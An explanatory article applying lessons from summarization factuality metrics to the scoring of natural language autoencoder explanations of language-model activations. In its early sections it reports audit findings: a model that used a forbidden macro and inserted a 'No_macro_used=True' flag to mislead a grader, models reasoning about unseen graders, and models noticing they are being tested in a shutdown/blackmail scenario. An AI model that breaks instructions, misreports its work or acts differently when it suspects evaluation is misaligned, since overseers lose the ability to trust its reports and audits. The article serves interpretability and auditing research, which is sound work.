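# Lessons from summarization factuality metrics for scoring explanations of model internals

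## Summaries, activation explanations and what it means to check them

A factuality metric scores how far the statements in a machine-written text are true to its source material. Researchers developed such metrics mainly for automatic summarization, in which a program condenses a document into a few sentences and sometimes adds a name or a figure that the document does not contain. English descriptions of the numbers inside a language model are a newer kind of machine-written text that needs the same scrutiny. The tools that write these descriptions tend to get the topic right and the details wrong, much as summarizers did. Summarization metrics are an obvious place to look for help, but they require a document to check against, and no such document exists for many statements about a model's internal state.

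### Activations and the texts that describe them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is usually several thousand numbers long. The activation carries information about the token and the text before it. Later layers use this information to predict the next token, but a person cannot read it directly from the numbers.

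People want these vectors described in English because a model's output can leave out important information. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the post announcing one of the description tools, gives an example from a simulated safety test. The company's model Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and learns something compromising about the engineer. Claude declines to blackmail the engineer and writes nothing about suspecting a test, but a description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If that description is right, Claude's refusal is weaker evidence of how it would act when the stakes are real.

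The shortest descriptions are labels of a few words for one component of a model, either a single neuron or a "feature", a direction in activation space that seems to represent one concept. A person or a language model reads the passages where the component is most active and writes down what they have in common, such as "Texas". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces automated labeling to OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 neurons. Researchers usually score a label by how well it predicts where the component will be active in other text. A label can score well by describing something that tends to accompany the real trigger, and it may then fail when the data change.

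In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer whatever a researcher asks about them. In their illustration, a suspect model plays the game Taboo, in which it must lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identifies both the goal and the word from the suspect model's activations. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and relying on that text alone, as any reader of the passage could.

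The longest descriptions are free-form paragraphs from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA is a pair of models. The verbalizer turns an activation into four or five short passages of English, without needing a question, and the reconstructor turns those passages back into an activation. The reconstruction score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. Given an activation from the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the verbalizer wrote about humorous verse, a rabbit and a likely punchline. Claude did go on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme, but the same explanation also quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

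A stray jacket is harmless in a poem, but Anthropic already uses NLAs in its audits of models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that during the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway and put the flag "No_macro_used=True" in its response. NLA explanations described the flag as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, call NLAs common in pre-deployment audits and cite a similar case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

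Researchers also compile such readings into statistics. Anthropic found signs in NLA explanations that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, against less than 1% of ordinary conversations. By November 2026, scoring a model's internal states had become routine enough to allow comparisons between releases. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the system card published with Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviews each audit transcript with interpretability tools, and a language model judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The quoted passage doesn't specify which tools. For Mythos 5.2, the evidence was strong enough to connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

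A wrong description of a model's inner state in a safety case can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat an explanation as testimony, or treat the absence of an incriminating explanation as clearing the model.

### The likeness to summaries

Activation explanations are closely related to summaries. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the verbalizer's output as "natural-language summaries" of the content of activations. Before any reconstruction training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model summarize passages of text, then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the matching activation.

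Summaries and activation explanations are also used in much the same practical situation. A short, fluent text stands in for a large source that people would rather not work through themselves, and there are far too many of these texts to grade by hand. An NLA produces around 500 tokens about each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 activations from every transcript in their study of evaluation awareness. That comes to about 25,000 tokens of explanation per transcript, so an automatic score that takes little compute is close to a necessity.

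The errors are also similar. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation gave the correct subject but also mentioned a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not contain. Across their sample, statements about themes were accurate more often than statements about names or quotations. It helps to separate the gist of an explanation (its topic, genre or theme) from its specifics (names, numbers, quotations, who did what). When the source text does not support a specific, summarization researchers usually call it a hallucination, and people who work on activation explanations more often call it a confabulation.

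### A bakery, an angry customer and a refusal

The likeness has a limit, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a user sends a chat model this message: "The bakery on my street charged me £40 for a stale birthday cake, so write twenty one-star reviews of it under different names." An NLA takes the activation at the last token and produces three statements: "The text is about a bakery," "The activation encodes that the speaker is angry," and "The model is planning to refuse."

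"The text is about a bakery" is an input claim, a claim about what the model read. Anyone can check it by reading the message, just as an editor would check a summary against an article. If the explanation had given the price as £60 or placed the bakery in Leeds, a reader could have caught those errors the same way.

"The activation encodes that the speaker is angry" is a state claim, meaning a claim about one vector at one layer and one token. That vector may hold nothing about tone even if the whole message sounds angry, so reading the message isn't enough to confirm or reject the claim. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, in places before anything in the prompt pointed that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up on these explanations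 and found faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. A checker who had only the prompt would have rejected "Russian", the most useful word in the explanation, as a confabulation. Testing a state claim takes evidence from the activation itself, for example from a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read one property from activations.

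"The model is planning to refuse" is a process claim, meaning a claim about what the model is computing, planning or intending. Seeing whether the model refuses doesn't settle the claim, because the model might have decided to refuse only several tokens later, or might have been planning a refusal and then written the reviews anyway. Intervening gives better evidence. In the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with the words that went with it, had the reconstructor turn the original and edited explanations into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then often ended its line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time. This supports the claim that the model had been planning its rhyme, but testing that one claim took a separate experiment, which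 is much more work than computing an automatic score.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, draws the same three-way division and points out that only claims about the input can be checked against the transcript, while most of what matters for monitoring concerns the process. Anthropic's announcement acknowledges that invented details about the text are easy to catch, but that the same problem could extend to claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to verify. How far it extends is unknown. The error rates that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured cover only claims about the input, and a verbalizer that misquotes the customer's message may or may not be equally unreliable about the refusal.

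### Plausible, faithful, complete

In the refusal example, someone who had never seen the activation could have guessed that the model was planning to refuse, because chat models often decline to write fake reviews. The claim is therefore plausible whether or not it is true. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people, from faithfulness, which is whether it reflects the model's underlying computation. A third property, utility, is whether the explanation helps people reach their goals. An explanation can be readable and persuasive and still be wrong about how the model reached its decision. Verbalizers are especially prone to producing such explanations because they are themselves language models, which are good at writing fluent, plausible text.

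A faithful summary agrees with its source text, whereas a faithful explanation of internals agrees with what the model represents or does. In the Russian case, the explanation departed from the prompt but was apparently right about the model. Some authors define faithfulness more narrowly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audits individual claims in NLA explanations, expressly excludes the question of whether an explanation describes the model's downstream computation.

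An explanation can also fail by omission. Precision is the share of its claims that are true, and completeness is the share of the important truths it contains. If the bakery explanation had stopped after its first sentence, it would have had perfect precision but been useless to an auditor who wanted to know about the refusal.

A score that measures only precision therefore rewards caution. Denamganaï explains this through entailment. If a statement is true of an activation, so is every weaker statement that follows from it, including "the model is processing text", which is true of every activation and therefore uninformative. To counter this, he defines the informativeness of an account as −log μ, where μ is the fraction of activations of which the account is true. A statement that is true of every activation has μ = 1 and scores zero. If "the text is about a bakery" were true of one activation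 in a thousand, it would score about 10 bits (using logarithms to base 2), while "the text is about a shop", true of perhaps one in fifty, would score about 5.6. This measure can't replace a check on truth, because a false claim can be just as specific as a true one. Caution is also a problem in practice. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded a verbalizer for factual accuracy over a long period of training, its explanations became vague and hedged.

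Completeness is much harder to measure for activations than for summaries. An editor can list the main points of an article and count how many a summary covers, but nobody has a list of everything an activation contains. Researchers get around this by arranging to know one important fact in advance. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, used models trained to keep a secret word, gave the explanations to a judge and checked whether the word was among the judge's top three guesses. They reported the accuracy of claims about the text separately.

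Sometimes a known fact to check explanations against turns up by accident. In some transcripts of the blackmail test, Claude wrote that it suspected an evaluation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues detected awareness less often in the NLA explanations than in Claude's own words. This was partly because they had sampled only 50 tokens from very long responses, but explanations taken right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either. Counting false claims would have missed this omission.

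### The checks

Summarization researchers worked out several ways to test a text claim by claim, and each has a counterpart for activation explanations:

- Question answering: put the same question ("What did the shop sell?") to the explanation and to the source text, or to the activation itself through an oracle, and compare the answers.
- Entailment: split the explanation into single claims and have a model decide whether the source text supports each one.
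- Matching: look up every name, number and quotation in the source text, such as the £40 in the customer's message.
- One-claim edits: change "bakery" to "butcher's shop", leave everything else alone and see whether the reconstruction score drops. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports an audit of 1,517 claims from one publicly released NLA. Because the edited explanation is compared with the activation, this check can be run even on a claim that no source text could settle.

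## How word-overlap scores missed invented details in news summaries

Summarization researchers began checking summaries claim by claim because their standard scores barely changed when a single fact was wrong. The most popular score, ROUGE, compares a machine-written summary with a human-written reference summary of the same document. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the summary that matches the reference and the fraction of the reference that matches the summary. For ROUGE-1, with m matching words, c words in the summary and r words in the reference, F1 is 2m/(c + r).

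ROUGE can rank a summary with an invented detail above an accurate one. Suppose the reference is "The mayor of Leeds opened a library on Monday" and a system writes "The mayor of York opened a library on Monday". Eight of the nine words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.89. The wrong word breaks two of the eight adjacent word pairs, so ROUGE-2 is 0.75. A second system writes, accurately, "Civic leader inaugurates Leeds library at start of week". It shares only "Leeds", "library" and "of" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.33 and its ROUGE-2 is zero.

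ROUGE doesn't use the article, and it gives "Leeds" no more weight than "a". *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) shows this kind of problem with image captions. Replacing every "a" with a placeholder lowered all the scores more than replacing every "people" did, and it lowered BLEU, ROUGE's counterpart in machine translation, by 53.8%. An error also affects the score less as the text gets longer. A wrong city lowers the score by 11 points out of 100 in a nine-word sentence but by only a third of a point in a 300-word text. NLA explanations are several hundred words long, so even if someone wrote a reference for one, an invented name would hardly change its ROUGE score.

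### Matching meanings instead of words

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score that gives more credit to paraphrases. A language model such as BERT first gives each token in both texts a vector that depends on its context. The score then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second is the paraphrase. BERTScore can recognize the paraphrase by matching "imported" with "foreign".

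BERTScore also handles word order better than ROUGE-L. Zhang and colleagues tested both on sentence pairs, some of which were real paraphrases while others only looked alike, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured AUROC, the chance that a random real paraphrase scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ROUGE-L reached 0.536 and BERTScore 0.685.

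In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues write that BERTScore "finds it difficult to detect factual errors". This is probably because words like "Monday" and "Tuesday" appear in such similar contexts that their vectors are similar too. Their paper compares how people and metrics ranked 560 translations from most to least similar to their references. One translation had "English" where the reference had "the German language". People ranked it 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another moved a border closure from Monday to Tuesday, and people ranked it 413th, BERTScore 135th and BLEU 55th.

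BERTScore can also miss errors in numbers. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *FinNuE* that two sentences reporting revenue increases of 2% and 20% had a BERTScore of 0.97. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so 0.97 is less similar than it sounds, but BERTScore can also rank sentences wrongly. It rated "Revenue increased by 4%" as closer to the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than with 3.56% (0.964). Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which splits 3.56 into pieces, and to the matching step, which pairs 4 with 40 because they share a digit. BERTScore does capture some numerical information. When they changed a number at random within one sentence, it rated the smallest change as closer than the largest in 92% of cases. It was much less accurate when comparing changes across different sentences, scoring 48% in the worse of two tests, which is about chance.

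### Five summaries of each article

To find out how much these scores miss in practice, someone has to read the summaries against the articles. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had trained annotators do this for 500 BBC news articles. The articles came from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with the one-sentence introduction a journalist wrote for it. The annotators judged that introduction and the output of four systems:

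- PtGen, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network
- TranS2S, a Transformer trained from scratch
- BertS2S, a Transformer that starts from BERT's pretrained weights

In each of the 2,500 summaries, three annotators marked all text that the article did not support and classified it as an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, as when a summary calls Sadiq Khan the "former London mayor" because the article mentions both Khan and the mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source does not contain. If an explanation of the bakery message in the previous section confused the cake's price with the twenty reviews and gave it as £20, that would be an intrinsic error. Placing the bakery in Leeds would be an extrinsic one.

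One article in the study reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. PtGen's summary begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", which gets the party, the first name and the result wrong. Its ROUGE-1 score was 45.7 out of 100. BertS2S's accurate summary scored 66.7, so ROUGE did rank the best summary first. But 45.7 is well above the best system's average in the study, so a reader who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect errors.

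The table gives the results for all 500 articles. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word.

| Writer | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Intrinsic (%) | Extrinsic (%) | Either (%) | Hallucinated but true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 30.0 | 74.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 75.2 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
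| TranS2S | 32.3 | 75.7 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 38.4 | 78.9 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| Journalists | – | – | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | – |

BertS2S had the highest ROUGE-1 score and the fewest hallucinated summaries. Among the other three systems, TranS2S had the highest ROUGE-1 score but the most hallucinated summaries, while PtGen had the lowest score but the fewest hallucinated summaries. The ROUGE scores of these three were statistically indistinguishable, though, so we shouldn't conclude much from this reversal.

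The correlations with the human labels are better evidence. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.162 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.190 for BERTScore. It was 0.431 for an entailment score, which is a model's estimate of whether the article implies the summary. Noisy labels can't explain the overlap scores' low correlations, because the entailment score was compared with the same labels and the annotators agreed well (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.67 and 0.73).

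Maynez and colleagues also tried choosing the summary with the highest entailment score from the four systems' outputs for each article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for BertS2S alone to 31.5%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so a team that judged the change only by ROUGE would have rejected it.

The journalists' figure of 76.9% makes sense because they were writing introductions to news stories, and an introduction often contains facts that the rest of the story doesn't repeat. Systems that learn from such introductions learn to add facts too, and their ROUGE scores rise whenever an addition happens to match the reference. Maynez and colleagues argue that if hallucination is a problem for one-sentence summaries, it must also be a problem for longer ones, which are harder to write. That may be true, but the rates probably don't carry over to datasets whose references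 contain only facts from the source.

### Additions that were true

Some details the annotators marked as hallucinated were true. For example, the reference summary for the Goldsmith article correctly dates the election to 2016, although the article doesn't give the year. In a second round, annotators could use Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated summaries were true. About one in ten of the hallucinated summaries from BertS2S were true, and about one in thirty from PtGen. The test was strict because all three annotators had to judge a summary factual, and one unsupported detail was enough to fail it.

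Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, concluded more favourably that much hallucinated content is consistent with world knowledge and can supply useful background. Part of the difference may be that they judged names and other entities individually. When whole sentences are judged, one false addition fails a sentence even if two others are correct. To separate true additions from false ones, their detector compares an entity's probability under a pretrained language model with its probability under a finetuned one.

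A "hallucinated" detail can therefore be true. A checker who has only the article must treat the correct "2016" and the invented "Nigel" alike, because the article supports neither. Maynez and colleagues would accept true additions, but they acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. An unsupported detail in an activation explanation may also be right about the activation, as in the Russian case.

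### The same shortcut in question answering

By 2025 the weaknesses of ROUGE were well known, but researchers still used it to decide whether a language model had answered a question correctly. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines how this affected research on hallucination detectors, which give each answer a suspicion score without using the correct answer. Among these detectors, perplexity uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, semantic entropy uses disagreement among several sampled answers, and Eigenscore and eRank use patterns in the model's activations.

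Testing a detector requires labels that show which answers are correct. Earlier work often labeled an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was at least 0.3. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". The model's answer was "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of its twelve words matches the reference, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer is labeled a hallucination. In another example, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model's answer was "23 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer is labeled correct.

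Penalties for long correct answers were the most common error. By the ROUGE labels, the model Mistral-7B answered only 7.8% of questions correctly on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, the figure was 39.0%. The change of labels also lowered the detectors' AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong answer looks more suspicious than a random right one:

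| Detector (Mistral-7B, NQ-Open) | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The last row explains much of the rest of the table. If the labels mark long answers as wrong, any score that tracks length will look like a good detector. Under the ROUGE labels, length beat every sophisticated method in the table, and Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.894 for this model. Wrong answers do tend to be longer, so length helps detect them, but much less than it appeared to under the ROUGE labels.

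The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity and is calculated as a percentage of the lower score. As a percentage of the original score of 0.852, the drop is 31%. The drop is also an extreme case. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, perplexity's score fell only from 0.709 to 0.700, and on TriviaQA, another dataset, it rose from 0.733 to 0.789. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt narrowed the gap for most detectors, because the answers then looked more like the references.

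The judge is itself a language model, so *The Illusion of Progress* compares it with human annotators on 200 answers. The judge's agreement score with the annotators was 0.723, and ROUGE's was 0.142. But the sample deliberately concentrated on answers where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, which makes the gap look much larger than it would be on ordinary answers. The fixed 0.3 threshold was probably also responsible for a good part of ROUGE's poor results. Without it, ROUGE ranked answers in reasonable agreement with the judge, with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. BERTScore did worse, at 0.769 and 0.730.

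### What overlap scores still catch

Resemblance scores are much better at detecting that a text is off-topic or incoherent than at detecting a wrong detail. *DEMETR* (2022) tests translation metrics on deliberately damaged sentences. All but one of the metrics reacted strongly to an unrelated translation or to shuffled words, with values between 0.44 and 2.20 on the paper's sensitivity scale. BERTScore was among those that reacted strongly. A wrong number produced values between 0.0038 and 0.07. ROUGE-1 would miss shuffling because it ignores word order, but ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L would detect it.

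A low score is a reason to check the output, which may still be correct. The true sentence about the Leeds library scored 0.33, and the correct answer about *Pride and Prejudice* scored 0.15. Maynez and colleagues left a fifth system, GPT-Tuned, out of their human study because its ROUGE-1 was only 21.8 and its BERTScore was also the lowest, so the study has no human judgments of how faithful its summaries were.

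Overlap with a reference also helps compensate for a weakness of entailment scores. An article always implies its own first sentence, so a system could get a perfect entailment score by copying that sentence every time, even when it missed the main point. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend using entailment together with a reference-based score such as ROUGE.

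## Reconstruction scores for activation explanations

Nobody can write the reference explanation of an activation that ROUGE would require. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore score an NLA's explanation by how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. This score needs no human labels and can be computed for every explanation. As with ROUGE, though, an explanation can score high even when many of its statements are false.

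### From an activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA begin as copies of the target model, the model whose activations the researchers want to read. The verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token where the vector belongs. A language model normally looks up a stored vector for each token and feeds it to the first layer. At the placeholder, the verbalizer instead uses the activation, multiplied by a fixed constant. It then writes its explanation.

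The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the explanation inside its own fixed prompt and computes an activation at the last token. Because this activation comes from a description rather than the original text, a learned adjustment (multiplying by a matrix, then adding a vector) converts it into an estimate of the target activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. The loss is the average squared distance, ‖h − ĥ‖², between an original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. If both have length 1, the squared distance is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 2 for one at right angles to the original and 4 for one pointing the opposite way. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same scale with minus signs, because the verbalizer's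 reward is the negative of the loss.

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation over the test set, so the denominator is the error from ignoring the explanation and guessing the mean every time. If that error were 0.50 and the NLA's error were 0.15, FVE would be 0.70.

FVE is a poor guide to which NLA is more useful when the NLAs are for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of what a reader could learn from the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that differences between the target models make this result hard to interpret.

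### A verbalizer that begins as a summarizer

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because the target model has never received one of its own later activations in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train it on summaries, a stage they call the "warm start". They cut snippets of text at random points and record the activation at the last token of each. They then ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five most important features of each snippet that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, FVE is typically between 0.3 and 0.4.

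Claude sees only the snippet, never the activation, so the verbalizer begins as a summarizer that receives the text as a vector. The reconstructor's prompt also introduces the explanation with the words "Summary of the following text". One snippet, about Korean history, ends partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude wrote that the title needed completing, that the style was a formal chronicle and that quoted dialogue would probably follow. These are sensible remarks about the snippet, but whether the target model represents any of them is a guess.

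Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary documents instead of chats, where Claude might have had more opinions about what an assistant was thinking. They did not study the effect carefully.

Claude's summaries are probably not the only reason verbalizers talk so much about the text. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes an independently developed version of the method, whose outputs were often plausible but usually guesses about the context around the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the warm start for that version used question answering and the prediction of nearby tokens. Those tasks also teach a verbalizer to talk about the text,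 so the comparison is inconclusive.

### Reinforcement learning

After the warm start, training no longer needs summaries. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Training makes the explanations with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor is trained on the same explanations by ordinary regression, with the original activations as targets. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

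The loss does not require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, the text in some runs became garbled while FVE kept rising. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-started verbalizer's word choices also helps keep the explanations in English.

Explanations became more informative as FVE rose, at least in tests where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could anticipate what an activation contained. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy on one set of classification questions. The rate of false claims about the context was substantial and stayed roughly flat. This was a little surprising, because deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, so more training might have been expected to favour true claims. The researchers advise reading explanations for their themes and trusting a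 specific claim more if it recurs across several tokens.

Lek and colleagues reran the recipe on three open models and found that the explanations became less reliable. They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects into a single index, with both measured relative to the warm start. The correlation between FVE and this index during training was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so this doesn't prove that training for a better score caused the errors. But a developer who took rising FVE as a sign that the claims were getting truer would have been wrong for all three models. The difference from Anthropic's flat rate may come from the models, the judges or both.

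The same explanations also became more useful for telling similar texts apart. Lek and colleagues tested whether a judge could use an explanation to distinguish its source from a similar text, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability that the judge assigned to the correct answer after reading the right explanation with the probability it assigned after reading the similar text's explanation. The average log ratio of these probabilities rose from 0.6–1.1 at the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates. An explanation can evidently contain more information about its source and more false statements at the same time.

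### Training an NLA on false descriptions

Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much the truth of the warm-start descriptions matters. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way. They trained another on descriptions from Claude, which they told to identify the important features of each snippet and then write something related but entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude still correctly quoted the snippet's final word, "wheat", as it almost always did.

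Zhang and Turner then ran the same reinforcement learning on both NLAs. Afterwards, they took activations from 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims. Claude scored each claim from 0 to 1 for truth about the text, with generous partial credit. Zhang and Turner call a true claim "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text without describing what the model computed.

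| Warm-start descriptions | FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's text | FVE after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

At the start, the reconstructor reached an FVE of only 0.33 from false descriptions. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.68 without making the claims true. The normal NLA reached 0.70, so the two look nearly equal by FVE alone, although the normal one made about ten times as many plausible claims.

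The decline from 21% to 7.6% is at least as worrying, because it happened to an NLA that nobody had sabotaged. However, Zhang and Turner used one small model and 20,000 training documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's configuration for the same model. Their normal NLA was also far less accurate than the one Anthropic trained for Opus 4.6. The result shows that an NLA can have a high FVE even when almost all of its claims are false, but it doesn't give an error rate for the NLAs that Anthropic uses in audits.

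Zhang and Turner also planted irrelevant opinions, and training quickly removed them. In one experiment, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's descriptions. The warm-started verbalizer repeated it every time, but the sentence disappeared from all explanations within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the run. In a harder version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of explanations within 100 iterations and 0.6% within 200. By the end, two of 1,000 explanations mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

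A sentence that appears in every explanation can't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another, and it uses up part of a 150-token limit, so training favors dropping it. A false claim about Portuguese fishing villages can help, because it appears only with certain texts. Whether training removes a statement seems to depend much more on how much the statement varies with the activation than on whether it is true.

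### The paragraph about the last token

False explanations score well partly because a small true part can account for most of the score. *Some observations about NLA explanations* examines explanations from Anthropic's NLA for Gemma-3-12B. They nearly always name the kind of document, then quote and explain some of the surrounding text, and finally describe the current token. This format probably comes from the warm-start prompt, which instructs Claude to finish with the very end of the snippet.

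Removing the final part increased the reconstruction error far more than removing the other two together. Whole words were easy to reconstruct, while spaces and punctuation were hard. The suggested reason is that a word like "rhythmic" indicates most of what the model is likely to be representing, whereas a space could occur in almost any context.

Zhang and Turner found further support by training an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations, compared with 0.70 for the normal NLA after 780. An auditor can already see the last token in the transcript, so the part of the explanation that accounts for most of the score may be the least useful to them.

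### Why the score has a blind spot

Lek and colleagues show mathematically that some information earns no reward even with a perfect reconstructor. For an activation h and a guess u, both of length 1, the squared distance is

‖h − u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² − 2h·u = 2 − 2h·u

where h·u is the cosine of the angle between them. An explanation z rarely identifies a single activation. Many activations could lead the verbalizer to write the same text, and the reconstructor has to make one guess for all of them. Let μ(z) be the average of those activations, weighted by how likely each one is given the text. This is the conditional mean. The expected loss is then 2 − 2μ(z)·u. It is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ(z), which makes the best achievable loss

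2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The best loss depends only on the length of the average of the possible activations. If they all point in nearly the same direction, the average has a length close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel out, so the average is shorter and the loss is larger.

Lek and colleagues give an example with two dimensions and four equally likely activations, which we can call east (1, 0), west (−1, 0), north (0, 1) and south (0, −1). Without an explanation, the average is (0, 0) and the best loss is 2. Now suppose the explanation is "horizontal", which eliminates half the possibilities by ruling out north and south. East and west also average to (0, 0), so the best loss is still 2. If the reconstructor guesses east, it will be exactly right half the time, with a loss of 0, and exactly wrong half the time, with a loss of 4, for an average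 of 2.

For comparison, "east or north" also eliminates half the possibilities, but its average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71:

| Explanation | Activations left | Length of the average | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | East, west, north, south | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | East, west | 0 | 2 |
| "East or north" | East, north | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "East" | East | 1 | 0 |

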